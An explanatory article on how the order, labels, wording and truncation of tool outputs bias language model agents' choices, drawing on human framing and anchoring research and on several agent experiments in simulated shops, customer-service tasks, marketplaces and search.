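# How the presentation of tool outputs steers the decisions of language model agents

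## What does an agent see when a tool answers?

A language model agent is a program built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search or a database query, reads the output and chooses its next action. The output can be text, structured data or a screen. People use agents to compare products, book travel, search archives and draw conclusions from data. Somebody has to decide which record comes first in a tool's output, which facts get a label, how a rule is worded and which numbers appear. Researchers study how far those decisions change what an agent picks or concludes when the underlying facts stay the same. Some of this steering is an accident of programming, but sellers and attackers also do it deliberately because they have noticed that it benefits them.

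### From the call to the next action

When a Claude model uses a tool, it only emits a structured request, and other code carries out the operation, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that the request contains the name of the tool, an input such as a search term, and an identifier that later matches the result to the call. The surrounding program then adds the result to the context, which is all the text available to the model, and calls the model again. In a simple version, a while-loop alternates model calls and tool calls until the model gives a final answer.

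Code has to turn a tool's internal result, such as rows from a database, into text the model can read. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, calls this code the "formatter". It is easy to overlook because it does no searching or calculating, but every fact the agent gets from a tool passes through it.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that the choice between XML, JSON and Markdown can change how well an agent performs, and that no format is best everywhere. The same guide compares two versions of a tool response from the messaging service Slack. The detailed version takes 206 tokens (word fragments) and the concise one 72, but the concise one omits the identifiers an agent would need to fetch the replies to a message. Some systems also limit how much an agent sees at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, restricts tool responses to 25,000 tokens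 by default. In the shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the agent received a pruned version of the web page's code, without images, that covered only what fitted in the current window, and it had to scroll for the rest.

### One hotel search, five changes

An invented example makes the possible changes easier to see. A traveller asks an agent for a hotel in Porto for two nights, under €140 a night and within a quarter of an hour's walk of the station. The model requests a search. The tool finds 41 matches and passes three of them to the formatter, which writes "Showing 3 of 41 matches, in no particular order" above these records:

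| Hotel | Price per night | Guest rating | Walk to station | If the guest cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | €118 | 8.4 | 12 min | 90% of the price refunded |
| Brisa | €126 | 8.7 | 9 min | 90% of the price refunded |
| Cais | €109 | 8.1 | 14 min | 90% of the price refunded |

Brisa has the best rating and the shortest walk, Cais is the cheapest, and Alba falls between them, so an agent could reasonably choose any of the three.

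Now suppose the formatter reverses the list, so Cais comes first. The header labels the order as arbitrary, so the reversal changes nothing about the traveller's situation. If the agent books Cais more often when it is listed first than when it is listed last, the difference is a position effect.

Next, the formatter restores the old order and adds a "Close to the station" badge to Brisa. The badge repeats what the nine minutes already show, but it changes salience, which is how strongly one piece of information stands out from the rest.

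A tool can reword the refund rule without changing the amount refunded. Brisa's line now reads "10% of the price lost", while the other two still read "90% of the price refunded". An agent that rates Brisa lower because of this wording shows a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts differently.

A bug might also leave a stray number at the end of the output, such as "Average price: €240" from a search in a different city. The traveller then asks what a third night would probably cost, and the tool has no price for that night. If the €240 raises the agent's estimate, psychologists would call this anchoring, in which an irrelevant or arbitrary starting value pulls a later estimate towards it.

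Last, the formatter shortens its header to "Found 3 hotels". This omission removes the agent's only hint that 38 other hotels exist, and so its reason to search again. Programmers do ship tools like this. Jeffries describes a historical archive whose search tool printed "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched.

### What the human experiments found

The vocabulary comes from research on people, most of it decades older than language models. The standard source for anchoring is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune to give their subjects a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10 and 45 for groups that started from 65. Paying people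 for accuracy did not reduce the gap. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people starting from the number they have and adjusting too little.

The effect can occur even when nobody supplies a number. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same factors in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few factors and extrapolated, so the order of the factors alone set their starting point.

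*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing experiment. A group of 152 students read that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, and 22% chose it.

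The term "nudge" comes from *Nudge*, by the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein (2008). They call the person who organises the context of a decision a choice architect, and the arrangement itself the choice architecture. A nudge is any feature of that arrangement that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Their famous school cafeteria, where rearranging the food shifts consumption by up to 25%, is invented, as they admit. They also give a real example from Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam, where the authorities etched a black housefly into each urinal and staff trials found 80% less spillage. The fly only draws attention, without adding information or an incentive.

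Thaler and Sunstein observe that no design is neutral, because a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and that most choice architects do not realise they are choice architects. Both observations apply almost unchanged to tools. A programmer who lists hotels by database number has chosen an order, even if they never thought about it.

### Should the decision stay the same?

Such experiments challenge a rule that Tversky and Kahneman called invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986): "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". In one of their examples, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share who preferred radiation was 18% when the statistics were given as survival rates and 44% when the same statistics were given as death rates. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians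 than for patients.

To test an agent for invariance, a researcher can give the same model the same task with two tool outputs that carry the same relevant facts. The decision should not change. Four of the hotel changes are information-preserving, meaning that they neither add nor remove a relevant fact: the reversed list, the redundant badge, the reworded refund rule and the leftover average. Tversky and Kahneman also described a way to pass the test by converting every description into one standard form before evaluating it. An agent could rewrite "10% lost" as "90% refunded" and then compare. People rarely do this unprompted, and experiments are needed to find out whether agents do.

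The shortened header is different because "Found 3 hotels" and "Showing 3 of 41" give different facts, so an agent does nothing wrong by acting differently on them. An evaluation should check whether the agent claims more than its evidence supports. If it does, the formatter may be responsible for much of the error.

Other changes add evidence. If the badge on Brisa reads "Best seller" and is true, the agent learns what other guests chose, and those guests may know something useful. A list sorted by relevance also carries evidence, because a competent search engine puts better matches first, and reversing the list destroys that information. An agent that responds to such changes is not necessarily making an error. It can still overreact, by paying far more for the badge than popularity is worth, or by counting popularity twice when the guest rating already reflects it. Showing that the badge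 changed the choice is not enough to establish that the agent overreacted.

Logically equivalent wordings can still convey different information. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) proposed a stricter standard, information equivalence, which holds only when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of wording. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a measuring cup filled to the middle. Speakers are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears that phrase can infer that the cup is more likely to have been full. In another example, people describing a strong research team tended to count its successes, and people describing a weak one were less likely to. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30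 successes" out of 50 than to a team with "20 failures" out of 50 may therefore be drawing a correct inference from the wording.

How much of this applies to a tool's output depends on who wrote the text. The phrasing of a refund rule might reveal something about the hotel if the hotel wrote it, but not if one template produces the rule for every hotel. An agent usually cannot tell which is the case.

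McKenzie and colleagues' second argument concerns incomplete preferences. The traveller never said how many euros an extra 0.3 of guest rating is worth, so there may be no right answer between Alba and Brisa. In that case, an agent that picks Alba under one order and Brisa under the other has not chosen badly either time. That seems right for a single traveller, but the order still matters to the hotels. If an agent serves thousands of travellers and picks the first hotel listed in every near-tie, whoever controls the order decides which hotels get those bookings. The effect is therefore worth measuring even where no individual choice is wrong.

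McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established a leakage explanation for problems like the disease one, where both options are worded positively or both negatively, and the leaked information would somehow have to favour one of them.

### Why limited attention is a poor default explanation

Cherep and colleagues found that shopping agents responded strongly to order and to persuasive labels, and they stress that the agents did so without the constraints that shape human biases. When people respond to order or badges, the usual explanation is scarce attention. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, summarise the standard view that nudges exploit limits of human cognition, including attention. A person on a hotel site gets tired, skims, and stops at something good enough. This explanation doesn't obviously apply to a model with three short records in its context,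 because the whole output is there and reading the third record takes no effort of will.

A model can therefore behave like a hurried shopper for reasons other than hurry. One possible reason is training. Anthropic says models are sensitive to data formats because they learn by predicting text and do better with formats they have seen often. A model might similarly favour "best sellers" because the people in its training text did, but this is a conjecture, and the format effect does not prove it. Agents also have their own limits, such as a finite context or a window that shows half a page, but the effects of these limits need to be shown case by case. A remedy designed for distracted humans may not help a model.

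Frey and Ethayarajh use a concept from computer science that helps here, usable information. Encrypt an English sentence and, in the classical sense, it contains as much information about its French translation as before, but a translation model can no longer use it. For a family of models V, a text X and a decision Y, the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains for the best predictor in the family when it does not see X. The second is the uncertainty that remains when it does. Because the quantity depends on V, a given model can extract different information from two outputs that contain the same facts and look equally clear to a person. Frey and Ethayarajh call a change of presentation a mecha-nudge if it systematically influences agents without materially worsening the decision for humans. Their definition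 does not require anyone to intend the influence. A programmer who proofreads a tool's output and finds it fair has therefore not tested how an agent will respond to it.

### How an experiment isolates presentation

Testing whether presentation changes an agent's choice requires running the agent many times. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same hotel search can lead an agent to choose Alba in one run and Brisa in the next. A difference between two single runs could therefore be due to chance.

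Random assignment rules out most other explanations. Before each run, a coin toss determines whether Brisa carries the badge. The toss is independent of the traveller's request, the prices and everything else, so over many runs the badge is the only systematic difference between the two groups. If the agent books Brisa clearly more often in one group, the badge caused the difference.

Experiments also need to control for position. If Brisa is always listed first and the agent books it 58% of the time, that figure combines the appeal of the hotel with the advantage of being first. Counterbalancing separates the two by showing each hotel equally often in each position. If the agent then books Brisa 58% of the time when it is at the top, 46% in the middle and 40% at the bottom, the 48% average reflects the appeal of the hotel itself, and the 18-point gap between top and bottom is the effect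 of position.

Those 18 points are percentage points, the difference between two percentages. In relative terms, the same drop is 31%. The two measures diverge more when the starting figure is small. For example, a rise from 2% to 4% is only two points but a relative increase of 100%. Most experiments on agents report points, and formal measures of robustness often use the same differences.

In their main experiment, Cherep and colleagues used 50 pairs of comparable products and ten short sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!". They tested each combination under three conditions: no sentence, the sentence under the first product's title, and the sentence under the second's. This made 1,500 configurations. Placing the sentence under each product's title in turn let them separate its effect from the effect of being seen first.

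## Does the order of a list change which option an agent picks?

Cherep and colleagues compared products two at a time, but a shop's results page usually shows a long list or a grid. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) to measure how much a product's position on such a page affects whether an agent picks it.

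The shop stocks eight kinds of goods, including toothpaste, staplers, fitness watches and washing machines. A search in any category shows eight listings, based on real ones from Amazon, in two rows of four. The agent takes a screenshot, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. It cannot open a listing, so it has to choose using only the details on that screen. It is told that the customer has no particular requirements and that it should pick something that would suit a typical person.

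Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version, they put the eight products in a random order, changed prices, ratings and review counts by random amounts, and gave randomly chosen listings a "Sponsored" tag, an "Overall Pick" tag, or a warning that only a few were left. The analysis covers between 3,700 and 4,000 purchases by each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason at length before they answer, but the researchers switched this off, partly because a shopping assistant has to be quick.

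### What a place on the page is worth

With so many things changing at once, raw percentages would be hard to interpret. Allouah and colleagues instead fitted a conditional logit, a formula that economists use to describe choices from a fixed set of options. It gives each product j a score:

s_j = row + column + tags + β_price · ln(price_j) + β_rating · rating_j + β_reviews · ln(reviews_j) + θ_j

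The first three terms are fixed amounts that a product gains or loses for its row, its column and any tag it carries. The β coefficients measure how strongly price, rating and number of reviews count. The last term, θ_j, is a constant for each product that absorbs its brand, its description and whatever else stays the same from page to page. A second formula turns the eight scores into probabilities:

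P(j) = exp(s_j) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_8)]

It follows from assuming that random noise from a Type I extreme value distribution is added to each product's score, and that the agent then picks the product with the highest total. One extra point of score multiplies a product's odds of being picked by about 2.7.

For GPT-4.1, the estimated position effects are 1.045 for the top row and 1.122, 0.019 and −0.013 for columns one to three, with the bottom row and the fourth column set to zero as the baseline. If all eight products were identical, only position would affect the choice. The top-left product would score 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and the bottom-right product would score 0. Each product's share of the choices is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all eight exponentials, which is about 23.36. The top-left product would therefore get 8.73 / 23.36, or 37% of the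 choices, and the bottom-right product would get 1 / 23.36, or 4%. Without a position effect, each would get 12.5%.

The same calculation for all three models gives these shares:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
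| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

These shares come from the fitted formula, which adds a row effect to a column effect. If agents preferred one corner more than its row and column effects account for, the formula would not capture that extra preference.

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 strongly favours the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Claude Sonnet 4 is less likely to pick an item in the top-left corner than one in an average position.

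It is reasonable for the agents to trust the top row somewhat, since nobody told them that the order was random. Their column preferences are harder to defend, because a shop has no obvious reason to put its best product in a particular column.

The size of the row effect is also hard to justify. It is equivalent to the price increase that would make the agent equally likely to choose a product in the top row or an otherwise identical one directly below it. The price multiplier is exp(−β_row / β_price). For GPT-4.1, β_row is 1.045 and β_price is −1.612, so the multiplier is exp(1.045 / 1.612) = 1.91, and a seller in the top row could charge 91% more and still be chosen as often as the one below. The figure is 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger figures are rough, because the experiment more than doubled a price in only about one in a hundred draws.

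Comparing the effect of row position with that of ratings stays within the range the experiment covered. Dividing the row coefficient by the rating coefficient gives the increase in rating that has the same effect as moving a product up one row. This is about 0.13 stars for GPT-4.1, 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A difference of 0.25 stars is large on a site where most products score between four and five.

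Tags also affected which products agents chose. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" tag raises that to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowers it to 8.9%, 8.0% and 7.9% respectively. The scarcity warning had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to choose the product.

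An advertiser usually pays for a better position as well as getting the "Sponsored" label, so the penalty for the label does not mean that advertising backfires. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the gain from moving up a row is far larger than the loss from the label. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label cancels about three quarters of the gain.

### A preference that changes with the model and the format

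When Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study, the row preference reversed. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of being picked by about 7% with the preview version (coefficient −0.071) and raised them by about 80% with the official version (coefficient 0.586). Sales also changed, although the products and prices were the same. The Fitbit Versa's share among fitness watches fell by 25.1 percentage points, and different products became the most popular office lamp and toilet paper.

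A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran the same experiment in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much the same both times, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row significantly more strongly in September.

Position still affected the agents' choices when the experimenters replaced the screenshot with a list in JSON, the structured text format that many tools return, so image processing alone cannot explain the effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first record, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The models were still more likely to choose records labelled "Overall Pick" and less likely to choose those labelled "Sponsored". Telling them to ignore position did not remove the position effect.

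Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns over the first on the web page, but favoured the first record in the JSON list. Its preference therefore depends on the format as well as the rank, and a test on the web page would not have predicted its choices among the same products in the JSON list.

A later poster from the same project, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), prints part of such a list. Each record contains a title, a price, a rating, a review count, three true-or-false fields for the tags, and a product number, which runs from 1 for the first record to 8 for the last. Reordering and renumbering the list changes both a product's position and its number, so an agent might be responding to the number as much as to the position. The poster covers newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview) and again reports that position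 effects differ between models. The MIT Media Lab also reports order effects outside this simulator, in shopping tests of 17 agents in its ABxLab framework.

### Does order only break ties?

One could defend the agents by arguing that they use order only to break ties between products that are about equally good. McKenzie and colleagues' point about incomplete preferences would then apply.

The exchange rates suggest that the models don't use order only to break ties, because all three let a better row make up for a lower rating. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested this directly by having models choose between job candidates and between colours for a child's room. It found that order can distort a model's underlying preferences, and that the pattern of these order effects differs from the one in people.

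Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a correct answer. They showed the agents eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent failed if it bought any of the other seven, so picking at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
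| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models generally did better, and models caught bigger differences more easily. But Claude Sonnet 4, which almost never missed a 1% discount, missed the better rating more than a quarter of the time, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, missed the better rating only 6.7% of the time. The models followed explicit instructions, such as a budget or a brand, with few or no errors, so they failed mainly when they had to infer what a customer would want.

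In explaining their failures, some agents treated all eight products as identical. Others noticed the better one but bought another without giving a reason. Some argued that the low price was probably a display error or an outdated listing, or that they preferred the "standard" price. Such caution is sometimes reasonable in a real shop, but it makes little sense for a discount of 1%.

In these tests, agents often did not buy the product that had a small advantage over the others. When a small advantage doesn't decide the purchase, a bias towards one part of the page can more easily affect the choice. However, the tests do not establish that position caused the mistakes.

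### Which listings an agent opens and which it buys

ACES puts all the facts on one screen. On most shopping sites an agent has to open a listing to see the details, so position can affect the outcome at two points:

P(agent buys) = P(agent opens the listing) × P(agent buys, given that it has opened the listing)

Suppose an agent opens a listing in half its sessions and buys the product in 20% of those, for an overall purchase rate of 10%. If moving the listing up raises the chance that the agent opens it to 80%, the purchase rate rises to 16%, even though the agent judges the product the same way. Someone who looks only at purchases cannot tell this apart from a change in judgement. The two call for different remedies, because an agent that never opens the listing needs a reason to look further, while one that opens every listing and still favours the top needs to compare them better.

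In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did. Like people, they were less likely to open a listing further down the list, but position affected them less.

The effect also had a different shape, with agents least likely to open the listings in the middle. This resembles a known weakness of language models, which often make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text than at either end. When the shopper is an agent, a listing may therefore do better in last place than in fifth out of ten. A shop that orders its listings on the assumption that attention fades steadily down the page would misjudge which ones agents are most likely to skip.

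Wadi and Ma found that position affected the purchase itself mainly at lower reasoning effort. More effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. They conclude that displayed attributes may matter more than placement once people delegate the search to agents, and that an agent's exposure to position bias depends on its configuration.

This result may differ from that of ACES, where position affected choices as much as doubling the price did, because the ACES agents chose with their reasoning switched off. Wadi and Ma also found the effects concentrated in that condition. Both results fit the idea that a model choosing quickly relies more on position. The experiments also differ in other ways, including their models and shops, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The practical risk is greatest in products that run cheap, fast configurations.

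### Which record an agent reads first

Agents also read lists in tasks other than shopping. A customer service agent may look up an account, get back a list of orders, and have to open several of them before it can help. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested whether the order of such a list determines which item the agent opens first in *The Default Trap*.

The experimenters took 20 retail tasks and 20 airline tasks from customer service simulations. In each task, the first and last records on the customer's account were both useful, and it made no difference which one the agent read first. They presented the list in its original order or reversed, and recorded which of the two records the agent opened first. Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did every task three times with each list order.

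When the agents weren't told where to start, they mostly began at the top of the list. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna went first to the original top record in 96.7% of runs when it was at the top and in none when it was at the bottom. The share fell from 68.3% to 5.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 85.0% to 3.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the airline tasks, the drops were 80.0, 63.3 and 98.3 percentage points for the three models respectively. These effects are far larger than those in ACES, which makes sense because the agent had to start somewhere, both records were worth reading, and starting with one did not rule out the other.

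Telling the agents which record to prioritize overrode the effect of list order. Li and colleagues also gave the agents a short plan that named either the first or the last of the two records as the priority. Switching the priority changed how often they chose a given record by 100 percentage points in five of the six combinations of model and domain, and by 96.7 points in the sixth, regardless of list order. In a separate experiment, a single sentence stating the priority, without the rest of the plan, changed the choice by 86.7 to 100 points in the retail and airline tasks.

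So the agents relied on list order only when they had no better guide. This bias is much milder than the one in ACES, where an instruction to ignore position did little. The difference may be due to the instructions, since "start with this order" specifies what an agent should do, while "ignore position" specifies only what to avoid and leaves the agent to find another basis for choosing.

The result also shows how a test of an agent can mislead, which gives the paper its title. Suppose a developer wants to know whether GPT-5.6 Luna follows a plan that says to read a certain order first, and tests this by deleting the plan. If the order is already at the top of the list, the plan raises its share by only 3.3 points, and the developer may conclude that the model mostly ignores plans. With the list reversed, the same plan raises the share by 100 points. The model follows the plan in both cases,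 but in the first case the list already leads it to read that order first.

Which record an agent reads first probably doesn't matter if it reads both and a clear rule decides the case. For example, a refund that depends on the dates of two orders comes out the same either way. The order of reading can matter if the agent stops as soon as it finds something that looks good enough, runs out of tool calls, or acts on one record before opening the other. The first record could also affect how the agent interprets the second.

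Li and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from 1,080 runs in which agents carried out 40 tasks to the end, again with plans that named different priorities. In the retail and airline tasks, switching the plan moved the first read by 82.2 to 100 points. It changed the success rate by −7.7 to +5.1 points, and all six confidence intervals for that change included zero. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in the airline tasks, for example, the plan completely determined the first read, but the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time under one plan and 33.3% under the other.

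This suggests that a large change in reading order does not necessarily change the results much. But with only 28 retail and airline tasks, the intervals are too wide to rule out a difference that would matter to a business. The runs also varied the plan, which stayed visible throughout, and kept the list in the same order. Nobody has yet shown how much reversing the list alone changes the final outcome.

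### When the first offer wins

Order matters most when an agent commits before it has seen everything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this in a simulated market where some agents buy for customers and others sell for invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A buying agent searches for suitable businesses, receives a list of names and descriptions, writes to the ones it selects, gets proposals back, and pays for one of them.

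This let the team measure two kinds of order. To test the order of the search list, they used three identical businesses and changed only which came first, second and third. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often. The small open model Qwen3-4B favored the third position, choosing it 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors, where an even split would give 33.3%.

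The order in which proposals arrived had a far stronger effect. Every model accepted the first proposal most often and rarely took the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 with the contractors, where it accepted the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the overall advantage of answering first at a factor of 10 to 30.

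GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had clear position preferences in ACES but treated positions in the marketplace's search list almost equally. The setting probably explains much of the difference. In ACES, the agent had to buy directly from the page. In the marketplace, it used the list only to decide which businesses to write to, and writing to all three took little effort.

The preference for early proposals also has a different cause from a preference for the top row. An agent comparing eight products sees all of them, but an agent that pays for the first proposal may not have received the others yet. In that case it has stopped searching too early, and reordering the finished list would not help. Bansal and colleagues say the agents settle for the first acceptable offer. They call this anchoring, but stopping early explains it even if the first offer doesn't affect how the agent values later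 ones.

Taking the first offer makes sense if the others are no better, since it saves time and a hungry customer may well prefer that. But the agent cannot know in advance whether the others are better, and businesses will adapt to what it does. If the first restaurant to reply gets the order, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

Another experiment in the same study gives some idea of the cost. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

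utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If the average price is $12, a complete meal for $11 scores 24 − 11 = 13, and an incomplete one for $9 scores −9. The team then varied how many businesses the search returned. One would expect a longer list to help, since it gives the agent more to choose from. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to a hundred reduced the customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

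Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents do worse with a longer list partly because they rush to accept early proposals. They write to more unsuitable businesses when the list is longer, so the first reply is more likely to come from one of them. This explanation is plausible but cannot be complete, because GPT-4o was among the models most inclined to take the first proposal, yet it lost the least from the longer list.

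## Does the order of search results change what an agent concludes?

When an agent searches for a fact, such as who directed an event, what penalty a law sets or whether a treatment works, there is often one right answer. The agent opens some of the results and decides which to believe. If two sources disagree, it might favor the one at the top of the list, regardless of which is more reliable. Several teams tested this in 2026 and found effects ranging from very large to almost zero.

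### Swapping two search results

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) has the strictest test of order. It uses a program to invent small worlds of fictional people and events, so a model cannot answer from memory. Each world consists of 19 to 29 documents, which are typically 17 or 18 words long. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the designated right answer, two name Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant.

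The agent's first search returns one document that names Ashdown, one that names Morrow and one irrelevant document. Each result has a title and a nine-word snippet. In one condition the Morrow document comes first and the Ashdown document second, and in the other they swap places. The agent has three tool calls in total, and each search or opened document counts as one call.

Ten models were tested on 200 worlds in both conditions. Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the order effect for that model is uncertain. The other nine all gave the wrong name more often when the wrong document came first. The last column of the table covers only the runs with the wrong document first.

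| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document is first | Runs in which the agent declined to choose | Wrong answers after opening the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 pp | 64% | 12% of 175 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 pp | 67% | 16% of 190 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 pp | 14% | 34% of 165 |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 pp | 3% | 0% of 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 pp | 41% | 41% of 198 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 pp | 8% | 69% of 193 |
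| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 pp | 53% | 22% of 159 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 pp | 89% | 4% of 192 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 pp | 21% | 66% of 181 |

Xiao and Yu call this "anchoring", but "position effect" is the better term because the agent is choosing between two names, not estimating a number.

Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, without any tools, and varied which came first. For nine of the ten models, they detected no order effect and could rule out one larger than 5 points in either direction. The tenth, Qwen3-Next, showed an effect of 7.5 points.

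The two set-ups differ in more than whether the agent searches, so comparing them doesn't establish that order matters only during a search. With everything supplied, the agent has full texts instead of snippets, needs no extra effort to read them, and sees three documents on one side and two on the other, instead of one on each. Xiao and Yu also shuffled the remaining documents separately in each condition. Some models avoided wrong answers by declining to choose. GLM-5 did so in 140 of 200 runs with a wrong document first and in 127 with a right one first.

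### Errors before and after opening the right document

The agents went wrong in two ways, and Opus 5's errors came from stopping too early. In the 200 runs where the wrong document was listed first, Opus 5 opened the right document only 58 times, and in those 58 runs it never gave the wrong name. In the other 142, it gave the wrong name 43% of the time. The automatic scoring counted a few answers that only mentioned the wrong name, and removing the ones Xiao and Yu found lowers the figure to 37%. The snippets often contained a name, so the agent could answer without reading either document in full.

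MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 runs and gave the wrong name in 69%. These agents had already opened the opposing text, so requiring them to open it would not have helped. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu found that instructions that led an agent to open more opposing documents did not always make its answers more accurate.

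Still, "wrong" is too harsh for some of these answers. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant documents has used its three calls. It has one short text that names Ashdown and one that names Morrow, and no calls left to discover that Ashdown has more support. In a run that Xiao and Yu print, Haiku 4.5 did this, reported that the sources conflict and declined to choose, which seems like the best available answer. The 66-point effect for MiniMax M2.5 therefore mostly shows how the model chooses when the evidence is almost evenly split. When it had all five documents, the effect was half a point.

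The refusals also make the models hard to compare. GLM-5 has the smallest effect in the table, but it declined to choose in 91.4% of runs with the wrong document first and 86.4% with the right one first. When it did name a candidate, it nearly always named the one listed first. If it refused less often, it might show one of the largest effects.

The size of the effect also depends on details of the test. Xiao and Yu ran two earlier versions that differed from the final one in how they enforced the call limit or built the first page. The effect for Opus 5 was 7 points in one and 36 in the other, compared with 26 in the final version. The direction of the effect was the same for every model in every version.

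### When the text is already in the context

Researchers noticed position effects in long texts before agents were common. In 2023, Liu and colleagues moved the document containing an answer to different places in a model's context. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) reports that models including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 were most accurate when the relevant information came at the very beginning or end, and less accurate when it came in between. This effect became known as "lost in the middle". *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports that when the small model Vicuna-7B reads 20 documents, moving the answer from the first to the fifteenth lowers its accuracy from 62.8% to 51.3%.

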